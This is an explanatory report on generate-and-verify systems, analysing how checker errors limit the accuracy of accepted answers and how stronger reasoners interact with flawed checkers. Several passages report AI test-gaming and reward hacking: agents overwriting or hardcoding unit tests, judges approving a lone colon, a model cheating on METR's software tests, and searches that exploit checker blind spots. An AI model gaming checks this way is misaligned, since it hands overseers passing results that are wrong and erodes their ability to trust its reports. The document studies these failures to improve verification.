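# Can a Stronger Reasoner Make Up for an Unreliable Checker?

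## How a generate-and-verify system works and how its checker can fail

A generate-and-verify system has one component that proposes candidate answers and another that decides which to accept. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives as examples code generation filtered through unit tests, theorem proving with proof checkers, and mathematical reasoning with learned scoring models. Researchers call the first component a generator, proposer, prover or policy, and the second a verifier, judge or reward model. In this report, "reasoner" means any component of the first kind and "checker" any of the second.

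The arrangement is useful because a rough check usually takes much less work than finding out the truth. A thorough expert review might settle whether a program is correct, but nobody can run one on ten thousand candidate programs, so the system uses a rough check instead, and that check makes mistakes. Language models keep getting better at proposing answers. Whether this makes up for a poor check depends on what is wrong with the check and what has improved in the model.

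### One pass through the loop

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400. The checker is three unit tests, each of which runs the function on a known year and compares the result with the expected answer. The expected answers are "no" for 2023, "yes" for 2024 and "yes" for 2000. The reasoner is a language model whose attempts vary from one run to the next. It writes a function, and the checker runs the tests on it. If any test fails, the system discards the function and the reasoner writes another. If all three pass, the system stops and returns the function.

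One wrong program passes the tests. It checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, which gives the right answer for all three test years but the wrong one for 1900.

Suppose the reasoner writes 100 programs, of which 40 are correct. The tests accept 38 of the correct programs and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. They reject the other two correct programs because the test machine timed out. These invented counts determine the four basic quantities.

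| Quantity | Meaning | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that a single candidate is correct | 0.40 | Single-sample accuracy, pass@1 |
| τ, the true-accept rate | Probability that the checker accepts a correct candidate | 38/40 = 0.95 | Completeness, recall, one minus the false-negative rate |
| f, the false-accept rate | Probability that the checker accepts a wrong candidate | 15/60 = 0.25 | False-positive rate, one minus soundness |
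| Coverage | Probability that at least one of N candidates is correct | 0.92 for N = 5 | pass@k |

These terms have different meanings in different papers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats a defect as the positive case, so its "true-positive rate" is the share of defects that the checker flags, which is 1 − f, not τ. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses "coverage" for the probability that a system returns any answer at all.

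If each of N attempts succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Real problems differ in difficulty, so *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew N samples for each problem and counted the C correct ones. It then computed the chance that k samples picked at random from the N would include at least one correct one as 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k). Averaging this over problems gives pass@k.

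The two kinds of wrong verdict have different consequences. According to *Verify to Amplify* (2026), wrongly rejecting a correct step may produce an unnecessary "I don't know", while wrongly accepting a faulty one may produce an incorrect output. In the leap-year loop, a wrong rejection leads to one more attempt, but a wrong acceptance ends the search. The first program that the loop accepts is wrong with probability 15/53, about 28 percent, and a larger sampling budget doesn't change that probability.

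Developers may also use the accepted program in training. They can collect accepted answers as examples for the next model, which *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes as rejection sampling against a verifier. Or they can use the checker's verdict as a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys across 58 studies, the model writes several responses to each prompt, the checker scores each 0 or 1, and training shifts the model towards responses that scored above their group's average. Both methods treat the program that fails on 1900 as correct.

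Both τ and f depend on more than the checker. If the reasoner had never written the divisible-by-4 program, the same three tests might have had a false-accept rate close to zero. Han (2026) therefore argues in the theoretical preprint *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that a checker's false-accept rate should be measured on the generator's own errors, not on errors from another source. The true-accept rate can also vary with the difficulty of the problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference answers and wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

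### Four faults in a checker

The two timeouts in the example are random noise. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when, once you know whether the answer is correct, nothing else about the question or the answer helps to predict the error. A common example is the flaky test, which *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) describes as one that passes and fails on the same version of the code. Real flakiness only approximates the definition, since some programs cause more of it than others. Jarmak reports a study by Ge and Zhang of automated build histories from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran only 3.2 percent of builds, but 67.73 percent of those changed outcome. Developers rerun the builds they already suspect, so the second figure is a poor guide to how common flakiness is overall; *AgentAssay* (2026) cites a range of 2–16% of test failures in large software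 projects. The remedy for noise is to run the check again and combine the results. Rerunning until the first pass, without recording the attempts, makes the problem worse because, as Jarmak points out, the accepted set fills up with programs that passed by luck.

Rerunning does not fix the missing test for 1900, which leaves a blind spot, a kind of error that the checker accepts every time. A checker can also systematically reject correct answers. For example, one that compares strings rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi mention an audit of mathematics checkers which found that one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

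One study gives a rough idea of how much ordinary test suites miss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The contributions came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that scores solutions by running tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the test-passing contributions, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions. This figure is a share of accepted programs, and maintainers look at more than whether code works, so it is not an estimate of f. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their code after feedback.

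A different fault appears when the reasoner, or someone outside, can influence the verdict. A coding agent with write access to the test file could replace the three leap-year tests with tests that always pass. Without write access, it could still submit a program that recognises the years 2023, 2024 and 2000 and returns stored answers. Gupta and Joshi report that language-model judges have approved a response containing only a colon. They also report that an attack procedure allowed repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Accepting the colon is at first an ordinary blind spot, but once something can produce colons on purpose, the checker's past error rate no longer predicts its future one. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar line, calling a false acceptance exploitable when the model in training can produce its trigger often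 enough for the reward to reinforce it.

Finally, the checker may work perfectly but rely on a false specification or false evidence. If the requirements document defines every fourth year as a leap year, the tests written from it will expect "yes" for 1900, so they will run without errors but reject every correct program. Formal proof can fail in the same way, because the proof checker Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a given formal statement, and a person still has to write the right statement.

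### What "stronger" can mean

Calling a reasoner stronger can mean different things. The simplest is a higher p, as when the new model gets the century rule right 80 times in 100 instead of 40.

Drawing more samples raises coverage but does not change p. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 2024 model, solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The project's own tests decided what counted as solved, so the 56% includes any incorrect fixes those tests missed. Extra samples helped much less where no automatic test existed. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when majority voting or a reward model had to choose the answer, accuracy rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

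Longer search differs from more sampling because the reasoner uses the checker's feedback to decide what to try next. Hegazy and colleagues warn that a checker that is reliable on isolated queries can still accumulate false acceptances when its feedback is used this way, because the feedback can lead the reasoner to the checker's weak points.

A reasoner may also become better at spotting inconsistencies. In the leap-year task, such a model notices that the tests treat 1900 differently from the calendar. Only this sense of "stronger" bears directly on the checker's faults, and it doesn't help unless the system lets the model report the conflict and someone acts on it.

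A reasoner may also become better at finding what the checker accepts. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives an estimate of about 11.3 hours under METR's normal rule, which counts runs that exploit loopholes as failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that counting those runs as successes pushed the estimate above 270 hours, more than twenty times as long. METR considered neither number reliable. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model is solving more tasks or fooling more tests, since both raise it.

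### Two opposed intuitions

Intuitively, a better reasoner should make the checker matter less. If the reasoner is wrong 5 times in 100 instead of 60, an unreliable checker has far fewer wrong answers to accept. Stroebl and colleagues sampled programs from models of varying ability on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and reran those that passed its original tests on a much larger hidden test suite. Consistent with this intuition, passing programs from weaker models failed the larger suite more often, and the pattern held across several model families.

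The opposing intuition is that a better reasoner only reasons better from the same false premises. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes economic theory research in which one AI system attacks the proofs that another helps to build. It warns that when a checker fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attacks it tried didn't work. If the proposer and checker shared a flawed lemma, the procedure would not catch it, and a more capable proposer would derive more from that lemma, and more elegantly. The errors a stronger generator still makes may also be harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker that had no reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 percent as the generator grew stronger.

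These findings do not contradict each other. Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of test-passing programs that are correct, which rises with p even if the tests catch the same fraction of wrong programs. The two intuitions differ over where errors come from. A better reasoner makes fewer mistakes in its own work, but an error in the tests, the requirements or the shared lemma remains unless the reasoner has also become able to notice it and the system takes that into account.

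### Accurate outputs and justified trust

A checker that accepts everything has τ and f both equal to 1, so its approval carries no information. If the reasoner paired with it is right 95 percent of the time, 95 percent of the accepted answers are right. A second system pairs a reasoner that is right only 5 percent of the time with a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1 in 100 wrong ones. About 84 percent of its accepted answers are right. The first system's accepted answers are more accurate, but only the second system's approval is a reason to believe an answer one would otherwise doubt.

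Whether the outputs are more often right is therefore a separate question from whether the checker's approval is a good reason to believe them. Aksu measures the strength of that reason with the ratio τ/f. If the checker's errors are independent of the reasoner's, given whether the answer is correct, acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by τ/f, regardless of how the answer was produced. The ratio is 1 for the checker that accepts everything and 100 for the strict one.

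A stronger generator can make accepted answers more accurate even as the checker contributes less. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the false-accept rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the generator grew stronger. If we assume, for illustration, that the checker accepts every correct answer and that p rose from 50 to 90 percent, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from about 76 to about 92 percent. Meanwhile, τ/f falls from about 3.1 to 1.2, close to the value of 1 at which checking adds nothing.

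Trust in the reasoner can have other grounds, such as a long record of correct work, but someone must have established that record without relying on the checker in question. This matters most to people who cannot judge the answers themselves, including anyone who oversees a system more capable than they are. A checker with low error rates is not enough for them either. Jarmak separates whether a checker's judgment is adequate from whether it ran on the version of the program now up for approval, since a test job that ran on an outdated copy still produces a verdict. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, asks who supplied the specification and whether that source was independent of the model under test. In one of Yin's small case studies, the checker got all 42 of its unit cases right but then checked the wrong subproblems, because the model under test had supplied them.

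## How accurate accepted answers can be when the checker lets errors through

In the leap-year example, the first program to pass the tests is wrong 28 percent of the time, and drawing more samples does not lower that rate. This limit is a special case of a formula that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves for any system that draws N candidates and submits one that its checker accepts. The formula separates the reasoner's contribution to the accuracy of accepted answers from the checker's, so it also shows when a better reasoner can offset a worse checker.

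### The success formula

A candidate is correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The checker therefore accepts a candidate with probability s = τp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the system tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first acceptance. It succeeds on attempt k if the checker rejects the first k − 1 candidates, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and then accepts a correct one, which has probability a. Adding these terms for k = 1 to N gives a geometric series, and its sum is

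success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The second is the probability that the checker accepts at least one candidate within N attempts, which approaches 1 as N grows. Because a/s does not depend on N, more attempts cannot raise the probability of success above a/s.

Iyengar derives the formula for a slightly different system, which draws all N candidates first and then picks at random among the accepted ones. The proof assigns each candidate a random arrival time, so picking at random is the same as taking the earliest accepted candidate, and both systems succeed equally often. The formula counts returning nothing as a failure. It also assumes that the candidates for a given task are independent, which is not true when the reasoner adapts its attempts to the checker's verdicts.

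With the leap-year numbers (p = 0.40, τ = 0.95, f = 0.25), a is 0.38, s is 0.53 and the ceiling is 71.7 percent.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that some attempt is correct | Chance that the system returns a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 71.7% |

Ten attempts would almost certainly include a correct program, but more than a quarter of the time the system accepts a wrong one first and stops. Allowing a thousand more attempts would raise accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

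False acceptances lower the success rate by preventing later correct answers from being accepted. With a single attempt they don't lower it, because the wrong candidate would have been a failure anyway. Iyengar shows that the loss in success rate is at most N × f(1 − p), compared with a sound checker, meaning one that accepts no wrong answers, with the same τ. When that product is small, the checker performs almost as well as the sound one.

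False rejections matter most when attempts are few. In Iyengar's study of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a language model scored the agent's patches. With one patch per issue, discarding every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the filter threw out correct patches and the agent had no second try.

If f is zero, the ceiling is 100 percent for any reasoner with p above zero, so even a very weak reasoner can be used, given enough attempts. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Gemma-2B, a small language model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. But the eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts each, so no checker could have found a correct answer among their attempts.

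### What the reasoner and the checker each contribute

Dividing the probability of a correct acceptance by the probability of a wrong one gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × τ/f

The first factor is the reasoner's own odds of being right. The second is the ratio from Aksu's work in the previous section, which measures how strong the checker's approval is as evidence. For accepted answers to be 99 percent correct, the product must be 99. With a checker whose ratio is 20, the reasoner needs a p of about 0.83. With a ratio of 4 it needs 0.96, and with a ratio of 1.2 it needs almost 0.99, so the checker adds very little accuracy.

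When developers swap in a better reasoner, f often rises, because it also depends on which errors the reasoner makes. If f stayed the same, the ceiling could only go up. The invented cases below all assume that the checker accepts every correct answer (τ = 1).

| Case | p | f | Reasoner's odds | τ/f | Accepted answers that are correct | Wrong acceptances per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
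| Weak reasoner | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 | 83% | 40 |
| Strong reasoner | 0.80 | 0.30 | 4 | 3.3 | 93% | 60 |
| Strong reasoner, hard task | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.7 | 42% | 420 |

The checker is six times as likely to accept an error from the strong reasoner as one from the weak reasoner, but the strong reasoner's odds of being right are sixteen times as high, so its accepted answers are more accurate. They would become less accurate than the weak reasoner's only if f passed 0.80. On the hard task, the strong reasoner no longer has good odds of being right and the checker is still poor, so most accepted answers are wrong. Strength in this sense depends on the kind of task, so a model that developers would call strong in general can still be in the bottom row on the tasks where they most want its help.

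A checker that accepts everything leaves accuracy at p, as in the previous section. The same holds for any checker with τ equal to f, such as one that tosses a coin, though the coin also rejects candidates without improving accuracy. A checker that accepts only errors has τ = 0, so its accepted answers are never correct for any p below 1. Improving the reasoner only makes such a system return no answer more often, and at p = 1 it never returns one.

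Checkers with τ below f lie between these extremes and are worse than having no checker. If p is 0.90, τ is 0.20 and f is 0.80, only 69 percent of accepted answers are correct, compared with 90 percent of unchecked ones. Someone who knew about the fault could benefit by reversing the verdicts, but they would need correct labels from another source to discover it.

Many systems score every candidate and submit the one with the highest score, rather than accepting or rejecting each one. Iyengar shows that their accuracy is then capped at the accuracy of the candidates at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than a/s. In the SWE-bench Verified data, submitting the top-scoring of 16 patches resolved 4.4 percentage points more issues than the best fixed threshold tried. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest combined score from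 many weak checkers was correct about 43 percent of the time, while answers accepted by a single language-model judge were correct 46 to 49 percent of the time.

### A long run of rejections means a hard task

The formula holds for one task at a time, and putting averages across tasks into it gives wrong answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27 percent per attempt on a sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 percent of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61 percent, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second one. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B added 1.6 points on MATH, compared with the 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent.

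Mixed difficulty also affects how much to trust an answer that took many attempts. Stroebl and colleagues model this using values based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and the reasoner solves them on 87 percent of attempts. The rest are hard, and it solves them on 13 percent of attempts. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

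With these values, 84 percent of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58 percent on the second attempt and 42 percent on the third. The share falls because failing the tests makes it more likely that the task is hard, even though each attempt is sampled independently. After one failure, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58 to 17 percent.

More attempts never reduce the share of tasks solved, but the answers they add get worse and worse, which matters when wrong answers do harm. In the same model, if shipping a wrong program does as much harm as shipping a correct one does good, the third attempt has a negative expected value even when computing is free. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt has a negative expected value, and the best policy is not to use the system.

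Stroebl and colleagues found much the same with real programs, sampling 200 per HumanEval task. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. At lower penalties the best number varied a lot. It was much higher for Code Llama than for Llama-3.1-70B, and they could not explain why.

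### When a weaker model cannot catch up

With unlimited attempts, a weak reasoner's accuracy reaches its ceiling, a/s. A strong reasoner with one attempt and no checker is right with probability p. If p is higher than the weak reasoner's ceiling, no number of attempts will make the weak reasoner as accurate. In the invented cases above, the weak reasoner's ceiling is 83 percent and the strong reasoner's p is 80 percent, so the weak one could become more accurate with enough attempts, but it could not if p were 85 percent.

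The experiment by Stroebl and colleagues from the previous section allows this comparison on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. On both benchmarks, the share of test-passing programs that were correct rose roughly linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy. Many of the weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Much of the difference came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 percent of the passing programs were correct, and the trend was steeper among these tasks. One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another sorted a list of number words but dropped the duplicates.

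Some failures on the larger suites are less clear-cut. Stroebl and colleagues also show a program whose only fault was being too slow on large inputs, and one that raised an error on an empty list where other solutions returned an empty list. They note that the task descriptions are often unclear about such cases. They expect the ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this. They also did not check whether some models had learned the original tests during training, which would raise those models' pass rates without improving their programs.

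Brown and colleagues' results look more favourable to weak models, partly because the checkers differ. On theorem-proving tasks in Lean, where the proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated sampling outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4o, as the formula predicts for f = 0.

They also found that five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite issues. One attempt by GPT-4o resolved 24.0 percent and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7 percent, and each cost more than three times as much as the five DeepSeek attempts. This result is weaker evidence, because an issue again counted as solved if the patch passed the project's own tests, and a model with five attempts has more chances to get a wrong patch past them. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gap they measured if they had graded programs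 with the same tests they used to select them.

### Stronger models' errors pass more often

Iyengar used the programs released by Stroebl and colleagues to measure f, the chance that a wrong program passes the original tests. This chance rises steeply with the model's ability. On HumanEval, the tests accept 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between f and single-attempt accuracy is 0.97, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. Across ten models on MBPP, it is 0.95.

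Iyengar presents this as a replication, although the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Both works use "false-positive rate", but Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar means the share of wrong programs that pass.

One can fall while the other rises. An example uses the two measured values of f and assumes, for illustration, that Vicuna-7B is right 10 percent of the time and GPT-4o 85 percent.

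| Per 1,000 programs | Correct | Wrong | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 900 | about 14 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 850 | 150 | about 47 | 5% |

GPT-4o's errors are about twenty times as likely to pass the tests as the weaker model's. But its accepted programs are still more reliable, because it makes a sixth as many errors and writes far more correct programs. Finding its errors is harder, though, because the tests catch about two in three of them, compared with nearly all of the weaker model's.

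The finding has no independent support on HumanEval and MBPP, because the samples are the same ones. Iyengar added a new measurement on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, by running 80,403 programs against the public example tests and then against the full tests. The ordering was the same, but the measurement covered only three models. The HumanEval series also ends with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so how much further f has risen with the models of 2026 is unknown.

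Results are better for checkers that give a score instead of a pass or fail. Iyengar took 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers, and compared the scores they gave to wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With one fixed passing score for both Llama models, the larger model's errors passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its correct answers would pass, and the larger model's errors passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

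The likely explanation is that these checkers give higher scores to everything the larger model writes, right or wrong. The scores still separate its good answers from its bad ones about as well as before, and only the cut-off is wrong. Correcting it requires answers from the new reasoner that someone has already marked, so the fix depends on a source of truth outside the checker. A fixed test suite has no cut-off to adjust, so its owner can only add more tests. The evidence covers only two models from one family, and it shows how many checkers moved in each direction but not by how much.

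### Language models as checkers

A stronger model's wrong answers come from a different set of tasks than a weaker model's. GPT-4o fails on fewer HumanEval tasks, and the tasks it still fails could be those whose tests cover too few cases. Part of the rise in f might then come from those weak tests rather than from subtler errors.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, dealt with this problem by comparing reasoners only on questions that each had got wrong at least once. Fifteen language models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, each judged the answers of all 15 without seeing reference answers. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts.

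Errors still became harder to catch as the reasoner improved. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of wrong mathematics answers when the reasoner was Llama-3.1-8B and 17 percent when it was Qwen3-32B, which is the fall that Gupta and Joshi cite. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every checker. Meanwhile τ, which was already high in most pairings, rose only a little, so the ratio τ/f fell as the reasoners improved.

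Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, which a checker can notice. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. To test this, they had another language model look for surface-level mistakes in the answers, and it found fewer as the reasoners got stronger. But that model could have missed subtle errors in strong models' work for the same reason that the checkers did.

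Separately, harder questions lowered τ, while f showed no consistent trend. The checkers often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard questions that answer was more often wrong, so they rejected correct work. In 39.1 percent of the false rejections on hard questions, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. The invented hard task above made only f worse, but a lower τ also lowers the ceiling. With τ at 0.70 in that row, the share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 42 to 33 percent.

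On the hardest text-reasoning questions, the checkers' accuracy on correct answers and their accuracy on wrong answers averaged below one half, which is worse than chance. This happens exactly when τ is below f. So some checkers do make accepted answers less accurate than unchecked ones, at least for some kinds of question.

How much a checker adds also depends on the reasoner. Subtracting p from the ceiling and simplifying gives

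gain from checking = p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s

The gain is zero when the reasoner is always right or always wrong, and it shrinks as f approaches τ. In the invented cases, checking adds 63 percentage points for the weak reasoner and 13 for the strong one. Zhou and colleagues measured this gain. They drew 64 answers per question, kept those the checker accepted, and computed the share that were correct. With GPT-4o as the checker, the gain was largest for fairly weak reasoners and small for the strongest.

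As a result, checking narrows the accuracy gap between weaker and stronger reasoners. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before checking and 2.5 points more accurate afterwards, a reduction of about three quarters. This pair is a favourable example, because over whole subjects checking mostly closed 30 to 50 percent of the gaps between models.

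The stronger Gemma model still scored higher when both had the same checker, in line with what Stroebl and colleagues found for programs, but its advantage shrank. Somebody who chose it over the weaker model for use with this checker, on problems like these, would gain 2.5 points rather than 10.3. Zhou and colleagues also describe a case in which a weak reasoner with a strong checker matched a strong reasoner working alone and used fewer tokens in total.

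### A sound checker can rescue a weak reasoner, but not the reverse

The case for relying on the checker is strongest when an answer has many steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the reasoner gets each step right half the time. It writes a fully correct proof about once in a million attempts. If a checker can judge each step as it is written, the system can retry that step until it passes before moving on. With a checker that accepts all correct steps and no wrong ones, this takes an average of two tries per step, or about 40 for the whole proof.

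*Verify to Amplify* turns this idea into a theorem. It assumes a reasoner that has at least a fixed chance α of producing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. On its own, such a reasoner might get all L steps of an answer right with probability as low as α^L. The theorem shows that a checker learned from an expert's corrections can turn this reasoner into a system that is rarely wrong and rarely gives up. The reasoner can also be a group of models, as long as at each step at least one of them has the required chance. For example, one model could supply the calculus and another the geometry.

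In this set-up, the rate of wrong final answers is sensitive to how often the checker accepts a wrong step. If the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong steps in the 20-step proof, the finished proof is correct 82 percent of the time. If it accepts 10 percent, that falls to 15 percent. Wrong rejections do much less harm. If the checker rejects half of all correct steps but accepts no wrong ones, the number of draws doubles to about 80, and every finished proof is still correct.

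Such a checker is hard to get. The theorem assumes that the learner's candidates include a perfect checker and that the expert labels are right. The expert must also judge whether each step makes progress, since a system that collects valid but pointless steps may never finish. Forbidding wrong acceptances during learning can also greatly increase the total number of mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* shows that a learner choosing among n possible checkers can keep its mistakes to a number that grows only with log n if it may both wrongly accept and wrongly reject steps, but in the worst case makes n − 1 mistakes if it may never accept a wrong step. For 1,000 possible checkers, that is roughly 10 mistakes against 999. In the example that proves the worst case, allowing a single wrong acceptance reduces the total to one mistake.

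There is no matching theorem for a strong reasoner with a bad checker, and the success formula shows why. Suppose a reasoner is right 1 percent of the time and its checker accepts every correct answer and no wrong one. After 459 attempts, the system has a 99 percent chance of returning a correct answer, and 229 more attempts raise that to 99.9 percent. A reasoner that is right 99 percent of the time, with a checker that accepts everything, also produces a correct answer 99 percent of the time, but more attempts don't improve its accuracy. Reaching 99.9 percent would take a reasoner that makes a tenth as many errors, and this checker couldn't be used to tell whether a new reasoner was that accurate.

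## What happens when the reasoner searches for what the checker accepts

The calculations so far treat the false-accept rate f as fixed for each pairing of reasoner and checker. This is reasonable when the reasoner writes its answers without regard to the checker, because f is then an average over the wrong answers it happens to write. Once the system selects candidates by their scores, the wrong answers that get through are the ones the checker rates highest, and f poorly predicts how often the checker accepts those.

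In an invented example, a checker scores N candidate answers and the system submits the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a 0.4 chance of being correct, a 0.599 chance of being wrong in an ordinary way that the checker scores low, and a 0.001 chance of being wrong in a way that triggers a fault in the checker and scores higher than a correct answer. The submitted answer is correct if at least one candidate is correct and none triggers the fault, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.599^N.

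| Candidates drawn (N) | Chance that some candidate is correct | Chance that the submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

The checker misjudges only one wrong answer in 600. If the system stopped at the first high-scoring answer, its accuracy would level off at 99.8 percent, the precision ceiling from the previous section. Because the system picks the highest-scoring answer instead, its accuracy rises, peaks and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation, meaning that the checker's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising.

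A stronger reasoner with a higher p reaches the peak sooner. The start of the collapse depends on how often the reasoner writes answers that trigger the fault. That rate is constant in the table, but a reasoner that learns from the checker's verdicts can raise it during the search.

### The worst-case false-accept rate

Aksu describes the extreme case as a game. The designer fixes the checker, and the reasoner then writes whatever is accepted most often, even if every answer is wrong. Let f† be the highest acceptance rate any reasoner could achieve with only wrong answers. Aksu calls a checker Λ-robust if τ/f† is at least Λ, where Λ > 1. Approval by such a checker multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by at least Λ, whatever produced the answer. If f† equals τ, approval carries no information in the worst case, even if the checker performs well on average.

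In the leap-year example, τ/f is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. But the tests accept the divisible-by-4 program about as often as a correct one, so f† is about equal to τ and the worst-case ratio is about 1. Many test suites would do as badly. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, its f† is 1 if it accepts any wrong answer and 0 otherwise.

The definition assumes a reasoner that can find any blind spot. A real reasoner finds only some of them, so the false-accept rate under search usually lies between the average f and f†, and rises toward f† as the search improves. Aksu's theorem gives the limit but not how quickly a given system will approach it.

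According to Aksu, proof checkers and type systems are robust in this sense, while learned reward models and shallow rules of thumb often aren't. A proof checker applies fixed rules of inference to every line. If the rules are sound and the software has no bugs, it won't accept an invalid proof, no matter how capable the prover is or how many attempts it makes. This guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not express the claim someone meant to prove.

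A reward model learns from examples what good answers tend to look like. Nothing in its construction limits the score it can give an answer unlike those examples, and a long search is likely to find such answers.

### Formulas for over-optimisation

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To get ground truth cheaply, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

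They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling submits the highest-scoring of n answers, as in the example above. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To compare the two, they measured how far the optimised system had moved from the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). KL is the average, over the optimised system's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n without tied scores, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

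With d as the square root of KL, the gain in gold score over the original model followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, α represents the improvement from the proxy and β the rate at which it wears off. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

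Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and doesn't fall back to its starting level until d = 4, or about 24 million samples. Best-of-n moves away from the original model slowly because each extra unit of KL requires almost three times as many samples.

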